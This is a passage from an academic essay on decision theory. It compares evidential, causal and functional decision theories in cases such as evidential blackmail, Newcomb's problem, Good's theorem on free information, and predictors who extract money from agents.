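Both sides also claim that their agents do better. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent choosing among plans can always imitate one that responds to its observations, but not the other way round, so it comes out ahead wherever the two differ. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. Among people already facing the blackmailer or looking at the million, those who follow CDT do better. Over a lifetime, people who refuse to pay may do better because they receive fewer threats, but somebody might equally punish them for their decision theory.

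Schwarz would rather change what agents want. A causal agent too proud to submit to blackmail will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate with it in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Pride could protect Fallenstein's agent too, but only if its dislike of paying outweighed the $50 million that paying seems to save.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* tries to make the axiom easier to accept by describing such choices as "cooperating with your past self", a consideration separate from decision theory. This may explain why somebody would follow a plan at a loss. But it makes the axiom optional for agents that don't care about cooperating with their past selves, so the axiom no longer implies that paying the researcher is irrational.

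Another worry is about control. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a post on Schwarz's blog, discusses a case of Ahmed's in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

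| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Once the agent has decided on its boxes, it is almost certain that the prediction was right and bets accordingly. But each plan with that bet does worse, in both columns, than some plan with the opposite bet. According to the post, this doesn't count against CDT, because at each stage the agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices as if they were somebody else's. Ranking whole plans assumes that the agent controls all its choices at once.

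Meacham acknowledges a drawback of this kind. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but expects that she would give in and drink if she went. The best plan is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive decision theory she should go. Restricting the axiom to plans that an agent expects to carry out would mean she should stay home, but it would also allow an agent that expects to pay the researcher to do so.

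### How early "in advance" has to be

Fallenstein's agent can evaluate its plans from any moment before it receives the message, even one after the researcher has made the prediction. But the starting point matters a great deal for other agents. Suppose somebody switches on a program with the researcher's message already in its memory. If "in advance" refers to the program's first beliefs, those beliefs include the message, and an evidential ranking puts paying above not paying.

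Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to give an agent's actual first beliefs this role. He prefers ur-priors, the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. These protect the program because they don't take the message into account. Another version of his theory uses the agent's current utilities and its current estimate of what its initial beliefs might have been, so the agent doesn't have to remember those beliefs.

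UDT also doesn't update on observations. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* contrasts it with timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's, in which the agent does what it would have committed itself to doing given everything it has observed so far. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent therefore pays, but a timeless agent doesn't, because it has taken account of how the coin landed.

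Ranking plans as if you had no evidence also has strange results. In Schwarz's case Procreation, you are sure that having a child would make your life miserable, but you would rather exist miserably than not at all. You believe that your father faced the same choice and reasoned as you do. Schwarz uses this case against FDT, under which you should have the child. You should also have the child if you rank plans evidentially from before you knew that you existed, because a plan not to have children is evidence that your father had none, and so that you don't exist. If you start from beliefs that include your own existence, you can stay childless.

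If the agent ranks plans causally, a late starting point leaves it open to a different threat. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail", a researcher obtains a program's original source code and can release a virus that would cost both of them $150 million. The program could stop the virus only by paying $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. The program has a chance to rewrite itself beforehand.

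The program ought to rewrite itself so that it never pays. But the researcher's prediction is based on the original code, which the program's present choice can't causally affect, so a program that ranks plans causally from any time after its creation finds no benefit in the rewrite. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to stay as it is, it would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite, since being unable to pay the researcher would cost it $50 million more. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent must take account of logical connections to its copies as well as choose among plans.

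### Being the predictor's simulation

An evidential agent may refuse even without an axiom about plans. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, notes that a predictor may work by simulating the agent. The simulation works only if the simulated agent can't tell that it is simulated. An agent reading the researcher's message should therefore allow that it may be the simulation, whose answer will decide whether the real agent ever gets a message. Treutlein argues that this makes the agent's reasoning "more updateless", because it doesn't yet know whether it is real or simulated.

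Suppose the researcher simulates the agent once, and both copies, the real agent and the simulation, care about the real agent's money. The simulation always reads the message. The real agent reads it only if either there is no scandal and it will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. One way to assign probabilities is to weight each possible world by the number of copies in it that read the message.

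| | Copies reading the message if there is a scandal | Copies reading it if there is no scandal | Probability of a scandal, given that one is reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays | 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Agent that refuses | 2 | 1 | 0.8% |

For the refuser, the probability is (0.004 × 2) / (0.004 × 2 + 0.996 × 1), or about 0.8%. Refusing is still slightly bad news. Under EDT, the agent expects to lose about $100.1 million if it pays and $1.2 million if it refuses, so it refuses.

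*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* suggests that the possibility of being in a simulation would make both EDT and CDT updateless. With this weighting, that is too optimistic about EDT, because the agent would still pay up to about $900,000 for the difference between 0.2% and 0.8%. EDT does no better with the termite letter, which demands $1,000 when the prior probability of termites is 50%. The probability becomes one third for payers and two thirds for refusers, so the homeowner expects to lose $334,000 if she pays and $667,000 if she refuses. She would therefore pay unless the predictor ran about a thousand simulations instead of one.

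A different weighting removes the problem. If the agent learns only that at least one copy is reading the message, it learns nothing about the scandal, because the simulation reads the message in any case. The probability of a scandal stays at 0.4% whatever the agent does, so it refuses to pay any amount. This weighting is the Relevance Limiting Thesis, under which John also refused to pay his captors.

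But the researcher could adapt Isaacs and Levinstein's trick with bright and dim lights, by tossing a coin to decide which copy's message is in blue and which is in black. If two copies read the message, one of them is sure to see blue. If only the simulation reads it, the chance that a copy sees blue is one half. This restores the 0.2% and 0.8% under either weighting, as long as the agent is sure that it would give the same answer to both colours. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* also objects to choosing a weighting because it suits EDT, since what an agent should believe about its location is a separate question from how it should act.

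Cooper and colleagues point out that a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem might also take one box, because if it is the predictor's simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the simulation, and it cares about what the real agent wins, the expected gain from one-boxing is $500,000 and the expected loss is $500.

All of this requires the predictor to run a simulation that, for all the agent knows, could be the agent itself. A researcher might instead predict the agent's choice by proving a theorem about its code or by looking at how similar programs have behaved. Then only the real agent reads the message, so an EDT agent that knows how the prediction was made is certain that it is real, and it pays the $100 million.

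## Never paying to avoid free information

An EDT agent that knows it will pay if the researcher's message arrives, and can't bind itself to refuse, has a good reason not to read the message. Avoiding information in this way looks like a separate fault, and it suggests another axiom, that an agent should never pay to avoid free information before making a choice.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that looking at free evidence before choosing can't lower an agent's expected utility, which seems to support the axiom. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

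Suppose a bet on a horse wins or loses $1 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average. A tipster forecasts a win half the time. The horse has a 70% chance of winning after that forecast and a 30% chance otherwise. An agent that listens first bets only when the tipster forecasts a win. It gains 40 cents on average from each bet and bets half the time, so listening is worth 20 cents.

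The general proof is short. Let h range over the states, p over the things the agent might observe, and a over the available acts. Then:

Σ_p max_a Σ_h Pr(h and p) · u(a, h) ≥ max_a Σ_p Σ_h Pr(h and p) · u(a, h)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then picking the best act for each observation. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act now. An agent that looks can still use that same act after every observation, so it can't do worse. Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income after tax. If it can choose the best tax regime for each state, it does at least as well as with one regime for the whole country.

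Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, nevertheless calls the conclusion "clearly false" and looks for what the proof takes for granted. It needs at least these assumptions:

- Looking costs nothing and doesn't affect anything that the results of the acts depend on.
- The agent learns which one of several mutually exclusive answers is true, conditions on it, and then maximises expected utility. It knows beforehand that it will do so.
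- Neither looking nor the later act is evidence about the states or about what the agent will see.

Under these assumptions, the agent now always endorses the choice it will make later. Good doesn't state the third assumption in his proof. It comes with Savage's framework, where each state has the same probability whatever the agent does.

EDT drops the third assumption. Before looking, an EDT agent values an act by:

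EDT(a) = Σ_p Pr(p | a) · EDT(a, given p)

Once the agent has seen p, it compares acts by the last factor alone and ignores Pr(p | a), which measures how strongly the act indicates p. One act can therefore look better than another after every possible observation and still look worse beforehand.

### Paying not to see into the box

This happens in a case that Isaacs and Levinstein call Optional Newcomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent that sees the contents takes both boxes, whether the opaque box holds a million dollars or nothing, as it does when both boxes are transparent.

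The agent can foresee this. With a 99% reliable predictor, it expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't look and so takes one box. It would therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (Wells 2019) gives the figure as $799,000 for a 90% reliable predictor.

A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so it keeps its dollar. But Wells points out that the evidential agents end up richer on average after paying, so an agent can break the axiom and do better than one that satisfies it. Someone who looked for free and took only the opaque box whatever she saw would do better than either, although Wells considers it insane to take only a box one can see is empty. The best-plan axiom avoids the fee only by requiring that choice, which many people find hard to accept.

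### Blocking the researcher's message

In the comments under Fallenstein's post, Demski concluded that an EDT agent isn't really happy to pay for good news, because it would block the researcher's e-mails if forewarned. He still found this an odd way of managing the news.

The agent would pay up to $99.6 million for a spam filter, because the filter would cut its expected loss from the payer's $100.2 million to the refuser's $0.6 million.

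The agent has to block the message before learning whether one has come, because after that it wants to pay.

Followers of CDT and FDT expect to refuse, so they wouldn't buy the filter. But the researcher could also sell the filter to an EDT agent, by charging $99 million for a promise never to write. The researcher then wouldn't need to find out about the scandal.

The axiom forbids buying the filter but allows paying the $100 million, because paying doesn't avoid any information. An EDT agent with only this axiom added would have to leave its inbox open and would then pay the researcher. It would be worse off than an ordinary EDT agent that could buy a cheap filter.

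### Restraining oneself and buying good news

Fallenstein replied to Demski that the filter reflects EDT's instability under self-modification, meaning that an EDT agent would sometimes change how it decides if it could. The agent pays because it disapproves of what it would otherwise do and paying changes what it does, just as a CDT agent buys the potion before Newcomb's problem.

Isaacs and Levinstein use this point to distinguish Optional Newcomb from Torture, where John pays to rig the light. They write that John "buys himself nothing" because no later decision depends on his payment.

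An agent can also pay for good news without paying to restrain itself. For example, a naive EDT agent expects its later self to do whatever it now prefers. It sees no need for a filter because it expects to refuse the researcher. It then opens the message, comes to prefer paying, and pays $100 million. In Optional Newcomb, it takes the free look because it expects to take one box, but then takes both. This agent passes the information test in both cases only because it is wrong about what it will do.

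### Wells's coin toss

Wells wanted a case in which evidential agents end up poorer even though everyone has the same opportunities. He accepts causal decision theorists' usual reply about Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers get rich because the predictor favours them. In his own case, a fair coin determines what is in a box, so nobody's character affects the prize. The box contains a cheque for $6,000 if the coin lands heads and an invoice for $4,000 if it lands tails. The agent must take the box, either for free or for $3,000.

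Wells adds a light to the case, so that paying $3,000 for a box the agent could take for free is no longer obviously foolish. A predictor has forecast whether the agent will pay for the box. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expected the agent to take the box for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expected the agent to pay. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

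If the predictor is always right, the average results for agents that look are as follows. The percentages give how often each kind of agent sees the light on or off.

| | Light on | Light off | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that pays for the box | $3,000 (25%) | −$3,667 (75%) | −$2,000 |
| Agent that takes it free | $2,667 (75%) | −$4,000 (25%) | $1,000 |

Paying is better news in each of the first two columns, so an EDT agent that has looked pays $3,000 for the box. But those who pay do much worse overall, because they see the light off three times as often. This is Simpson's paradox, where a comparison that holds within each group reverses in the combined data. The researcher's message works the same way, except that a refuser who gets no message never has to choose.

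Before looking, the EDT agent agrees that it should take the box free. It expects to lose $2,000 if it looks, but only $1,000 if it pays the fee and then takes the box free, so it pays. A CDT agent looks, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average. However the coin lands, the EDT agent ends up $2,000 poorer than a CDT agent with the same box. Wells also shows that the argument works with a 99% reliable predictor.

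An evidentialist might blame the loss on the agent's inability to commit in advance. Wells answers that the causal agents can't commit in advance either and still do better, so that inability can't explain the difference.

Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He argues that Wells hasn't described any single decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed finds four problems one could extract from the example, and says evidential agents do at least as well as causal agents in each. He also offers a case where causal agents have the same opportunities as evidential ones and end up poorer.

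As Weatherson explains the objection, the two agents are in different positions when they decide about the fee, because one knows it will follow EDT when it sees the light and the other knows it will follow CDT. This is a fair point about the fee. Weatherson himself notes that a causal agent who expected to become an evidentialist before the second stage would also pay it. Given what the EDT agent knows about its later self, paying $2,000 is a sensible precaution, so any mistake must lie in the later choice to pay for the box.

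But the objection creates a problem for Ahmed, who uses the argument from riches against CDT. Weatherson points out that one-boxers and two-boxers also hold different beliefs about their situation, since a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty. If such differences make a comparison unfair, they also undermine the argument that one-boxers' wealth vindicates EDT. The objection also doesn't justify spending $3,000 on a free box. Whether that is wise still depends on the older dispute over whether good news is a reason to act.

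### Other agents who would rather not know

CDT also breaks the axiom, in a case devised by Patrick Maher. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) gives a simplified version. Professor Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if it is and losing $1 if it isn't. Before betting, the agent may look in the white box for free. Finkelstein has predicted whether the agent will look, and if he expected it to, he left the coin in the black box heads up.

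Suppose he is right 90% of the time, the agent starts out evenly unsure about both the coin and whether it will look, and the coin in the white box is independent of the other coin. If the agent looks, the fact that it looked makes it 90% confident of heads, so it will bet. But before the agent looks, CDT evaluates the bet using the current probability of 50%, which gives an average loss of 25 cents. A CDT agent that can foresee this would pay up to 25 cents not to look. An EDT agent expects to gain 35 cents by looking and betting, so it looks. Here CDT fails the information test and EDT passes, although CDT never pays the researcher or John's captors.

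According to Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, CDT always satisfies the axiom when looking is not evidence about the states. That result also requires the evidence to be independent of the later act. In Wells's version of the Yankees bets, the agent can pay to silence the predictor who announces whether it will win. If a CDT agent is sure it is about to bet on the Yankees and hears that it will lose, it must conclude that the Red Sox will win. It then prefers to bet on the Red Sox. Because the agent can't be sure it will always bet on the Yankees, it pays to silence the predictor, as an EDT agent would.

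Some players do better without information because of how others respond to their having it. In Weatherson's game with the demon, a player who follows EDT averages 42 if she sees the coin. If she could pay beforehand not to see it, and the demon knew this, she would say "up" every time and average 127. She would therefore pay up to 85 not to see the coin. So would followers of the versions of CDT that Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson defend, which also recommend "down" after tails. The same is true in more familiar bargains. If a blackmailer threatens only people who can receive the threat, somebody who would give in has reason to pay to be unreachable. One could say that information isn't free if having it changes how others treat you, but that would also excuse an EDT agent that the researcher targets because the agent reads its e-mail.

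The axiom can fail even when no one else is involved. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand points in one of 60 directions. A glance reveals the hand's position only to within one place on either side. Bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win. Before looking, the agent should buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, so "even" seems two-thirds likely and the agent buys the losing bet. The same happens wherever the hand points, so the agent should pay up to 60 cents not to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of what one learns from a glance. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that Good's theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise for exact probabilities.

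So the axiom mostly rules out agents that disagree with their later selves, whatever causes the disagreement. One response is to correct the agent's later choices instead of banning payments for ignorance. In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (1990), Maher concludes that CDT never recommends against free observations if the agent can control its future choices. An EDT agent with that control wouldn't need a spam filter either, because it could read the message and refuse to pay. But this control wouldn't stop John from paying, since his good news concerns what he may already have done. The control would also come too late for an EDT agent that already has the researcher's message.

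## Robustness to predictors

Most of the axioms so far restrict how an agent chooses or what it believes, in the hope that safety from predictors will follow. One could instead require that safety directly:

> If someone's only advantage is that they can predict the agent, then no offer they describe honestly will lose the agent money in expectation, judged in advance.

We can call this the robustness condition. The words "only advantage" exclude people who profit from knowing more about the world. Someone who knows that the favourite in a race is lame can win bets against any agent, whatever its decision theory. To check whether the condition applies, we can ask whether the profit would disappear if the other party had to guess what the agent will do. The condition covers Fallenstein's researcher, even though the researcher also knows about the scandal. If the researcher had to guess what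 the agent will do, paying would not be evidence about the scandal, so an EDT agent would keep its money.

"Honestly described" means the agent knows the rules, including how the prediction affects what it gets. An offer is something the agent can decline for free, so its cost is how much less the agent gets than one that always declines. "Judged in advance" means we use the average as calculated before the prediction, since EDT, CDT and FDT agree about that average.

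An EDT agent violates the condition, since its willingness to pay the researcher raises its expected loss. But the condition doesn't protect John, whose captors make no predictions. It also doesn't determine how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, because a two-boxer leaves with at least $1,000, more than she would get by walking away.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

CDT agents refuse to pay the researcher, but they violate the condition in another case. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe that she is right 75% of the time, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict.

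Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted box 1, so its chance of holding money is p₀ + p₂. The chance for box 2 is p₀ + p₁. These chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected gain of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer buys one of the boxes.

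Whichever box the buyer takes, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted that choice and left the box empty. The purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. The CDT buyer agrees with this figure as soon as it has paid. An EDT agent uses the 25% chance of getting $3 when deciding whether to buy, so it declines. An FDT agent also declines.

The seller can make a profit with any accuracy above 50% by adjusting the prize. If she is right 51% of the time when the buyer takes a box, she can put in $2.02 instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least a cent by buying one of the boxes, but loses about a cent on average by doing so. Unlike Demski's Dutch books, the scheme needs only one purchase.

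A causal theorist might still object that the dispute between EDT and CDT is about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the case to one in which CDT leads to a sure loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept this offer, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

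On Monday, a CDT agent forecasts its Tuesday choice as it would any other fact. It knows it will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept all its money by declining both offers.

An EDT agent that expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, just as an agent that expected to pay the researcher would buy a spam filter. So the fault seems to lie in the choice on Tuesday.

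### What causal theorists can say

The reply that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough is hard to maintain, because the seller only has to beat a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program, anyone with its source code can predict it perfectly.

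A buyer would do better by tossing a coin to choose a box, provided the seller can't predict how the coin will land. It would find money at least half the time and gain $0.50 or more on average. But ordinary CDT never requires the toss, because by CDT's standard tossing is never better than taking the box that looks best. The seller can also watch the buyer and empty both boxes if it tosses a coin. Tossing then causes a loss, so a CDT agent picks a box without tossing.

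Causal theorists can also argue that expecting consistency between Monday and Tuesday is unfair. Their agents already change their minds in Newcomb's problem, where they would pay to become one-boxers before the predictor examines them but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that change is defensible, because the examination ends the agent's influence over the prediction. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The reply also doesn't help with the original offer, which involves only one choice.

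The remaining option is to modify CDT. Requiring a ratifiable act doesn't work, because none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If the buyer decides on one box, the other looks better, and if it decides on neither, both look worth buying. Schwarz's advice to settle on the best stable state doesn't work either, because the only stable state is indecision between the two boxes. A seller who can predict how the buyer will resolve that indecision still profits.

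A CDT agent could instead follow the plan it would have chosen on Monday. This saves the $0.20, but the agent still buys a box when the seller makes only the original offer, because by then the prediction is in the past. The rule also makes trivial choices matter. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the plan that was best before its first decision, it takes one box. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes after the examination, so it takes both boxes.

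Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest a repair that keeps two-boxing but gives up exact probabilities. The agent considers several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judges each option by whichever set is worst for it. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so the agent buys neither. It also refuses the researcher's original demand, because refusing is better whatever the probabilities are.

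This repair fails when the researcher again promises payers a refund plus a dollar if there is a scandal. Suppose the researcher is infallible and one of the agent's sets of probabilities makes a scandal certain, as it would be if the agent refused. The worst case for refusing is then a loss of $150 million, and the worst case for paying is a dollar better. The agent therefore pays and never gets the refund.

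### Threats made only to those who give in

Soares and Fallenstein describe a more familiar way to exploit a causal agent, which they call Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and only a payment of $100 million will stop it from activating. The researcher is very cautious, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the program will pay.

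Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT agents both pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this and therefore releases the virus. An agent that would refuse to pay never faces the virus, so being willing to pay costs an agent $100 million.

Strictly speaking, this is not an offer, because refusing is expensive once the virus is out. One could extend the robustness condition to cover threats that people make only because they predict compliance. But that would conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle behind MacAskill's Bomb case, which requires an agent certain of what each act will lead to to choose the act with the best result. After the release, the program is certain that paying loses less, so the principle requires it to pay, while the extended condition would require it to refuse. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts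 this kind of consequence and rejects the principle.

Choosing the best plan in advance protects a CDT agent from Counterfactual Blackmail, but not from Retro Blackmail, where the researcher predicts the agent's behaviour from its original code. Soares and Fallenstein use this case to show that self-improvement wouldn't solve the problem, because a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would fix its behaviour only in problems that begin after the rewrite. Anyone with an older copy of its code could still put it in a problem that began earlier.

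### Arntzenius's bets

The bets on the Yankees and the Red Sox raise the question of how to measure an agent's losses. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, used these bets to answer evidentialists who ask why causal theorists aren't rich. The results below are broken down by what the infallible predictor announces before each bet.

| | Hears that it will win | Hears that it will lose | Average per game |
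|---|---|---|---|
| Always bets on the Yankees | +$1 (90% of games) | −$2 (10% of games) | +$0.70 |
| Always bets on the Red Sox | +$2 (10% of games) | −$1 (90% of games) | −$0.70 |

The EDT agent always bets on the Red Sox, so it loses 70 cents per game. Arntzenius says that a CDT agent would bet on the Yankees and gain 70 cents, on the assumption that it has no beliefs about which bet it will place.

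Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, make two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent, which they argue by drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backwards causation. The example is strange because an agent that knows it will win its bet, and is still free to bet on either team, can apparently decide which team wins.

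Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong group of bets. According to *Why ain'cha rich?*, a post on Schwarz's blog, Ahmed would compare agents that have heard the same announcement, because what an agent can foresee depends on what it knows when it chooses. Among those who hear that they will win, Red Sox bettors get $2 and Yankees bettors get $1. The post replies that this comparison amounts to using EDT's conditional expectations. The argument from riches would then assume the theory it is meant to support.

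The bets don't violate the robustness condition as it stands, because the agent can't decline them. An EDT agent that could decline would do so whenever it heard that it would lose, so it would never lose money. The bets are evidence against EDT only if we also count losses from choices the agent is forced to make.

### Which problems are fair

No theory can satisfy the condition if it covers every loss to a predictor, including losses the agent can't decline. A predictor could read an agent's code and honestly announce a $1,000 fine for following FDT, and another could fine agents that follow EDT or CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any theory does worse than some other theory in a problem that rewards agents simply for using the other one. They concentrate on voluntary losses because such a problem provides no general way to make an agent give up money it could have kept.

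The usual way to exclude the fine without excluding threats is to restrict the condition to fair problems. In a fair problem, an agent's outcome depends on what it does or would do, not on why. Two agents with the same plan must therefore have the same chance of each outcome. The fine is unfair because an FDT agent fares differently from an agent that acts in exactly the same way out of habit.

Evidential blackmail is fair by this definition, because the researcher considers whether the agent would pay, not which theory leads it to pay. Newcomb's problem, the two-box offer and Counterfactual Blackmail are also fair.

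Restricting the condition to fair problems makes it possible to satisfy. In a fair problem, each plan has a single expected value before the prediction is made, and an agent that follows the plan with the highest value does at least as well as one that always declines. But this also means the definition suits theories that choose among plans, so opponents of those theories have reason to question it.

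*Why ain'cha rich?* argues that comparing agents' winnings is useful only if the agents face the same choice. In its example, causal theorists at a dinner choose from a five-star menu, while evidentialists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would take the causal theorists' better meal as evidence for CDT. In less obvious cases, the theories disagree about what counts as the same choice, and each standard favours different acts.

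| What must be the same for the agents we compare | Better act in Newcomb's problem | Better act in evidential blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| What they know when they choose | One box | Pay |
| All facts outside their control, read causally | Two boxes | Refuse |
| Their situation before the prediction | One box | Refuse |

The post prefers the comparison in the middle row but concedes that nobody can justify their choice of row without begging the question. Weatherson is less sceptical, and thinks evidentialists can't coherently defend their theory on the grounds that its followers end up richer. His objection doesn't apply to theories such as FDT, which don't judge each choice only by what can still happen.

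The lack of a neutral standard is a serious problem for anyone who wants to settle Newcomb's problem by counting money. It matters less in evidential blackmail, where the causal comparison and the comparison made in advance both favour refusing. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is long-run wealth creation rather than long-run wealth. Paying the researcher also does badly by that standard, because it leaves the agent $100 million poorer whether or not there is a scandal. An evidentialist can still insist on comparing only agents that hold the message, but must then reject the other two comparisons.

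Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesian decision theory for agents that prepare for the worst of many possible environments. It has a stricter formal condition called pseudocausality, which roughly requires that what an agent would do in a situation that can't arise under its plan does not affect what happens to it. Evidential blackmail satisfies this condition because both payers and refusers have some chance of getting the message. Counterfactual Blackmail by an infallible researcher violates it, because what a refuser would do on seeing the virus is the only reason it never sees it. If the researcher occasionally releases the virus by mistake, the situation can arise under either plan and the problem satisfies the condition.

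### When the predictor lies

An agent that ranks its plans as it would have before the prediction, and accounts for logical connections to its copies, does well in all these cases. It buys no box, keeps its $0.20, refuses both of Soares and Fallenstein's blackmailers and bets on the Yankees. But it relies on predictors to describe their offers honestly.

Counterfactual mugging shows how a liar could exploit this. Suppose someone tells the agent that a fair coin has landed heads, asks for $100, and claims that after tails they would have given it $10,000 if it was the kind of agent that pays. In fact, there was no coin and no prize. CDT and EDT agents would keep their money even if the story were true. An agent that follows the best plan may pay, and it can't check the claim by waiting, because the claim is about what would have happened after tails.

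Let q be the agent's probability, before it meets anyone, that a predictor of this kind is honest. A plan to pay gains $4,950 on average from an honest predictor and loses $100 to a liar, who always reports heads. Paying is the better plan if 4,950q exceeds 100(1 − q), so the agent pays if q is more than about 2%.

This doesn't violate the robustness condition, which covers only honest offers, but it limits how much protection the condition provides. Any agent can lose money to a liar, but an EDT agent that paid a researcher who lied about the procedure might learn of the lie when it was exposed. The plan-based agent has to look for indirect evidence, such as whether anyone ever turns up after tails with $10,000. If nobody does, honest predictors are probably rare. But the agent may have to pay several times before it can be confident of that, and a liar can promise more in response. If the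 promised prize is $1 million, the agent pays unless it thinks that fewer than about one in 5,000 such predictors are honest.
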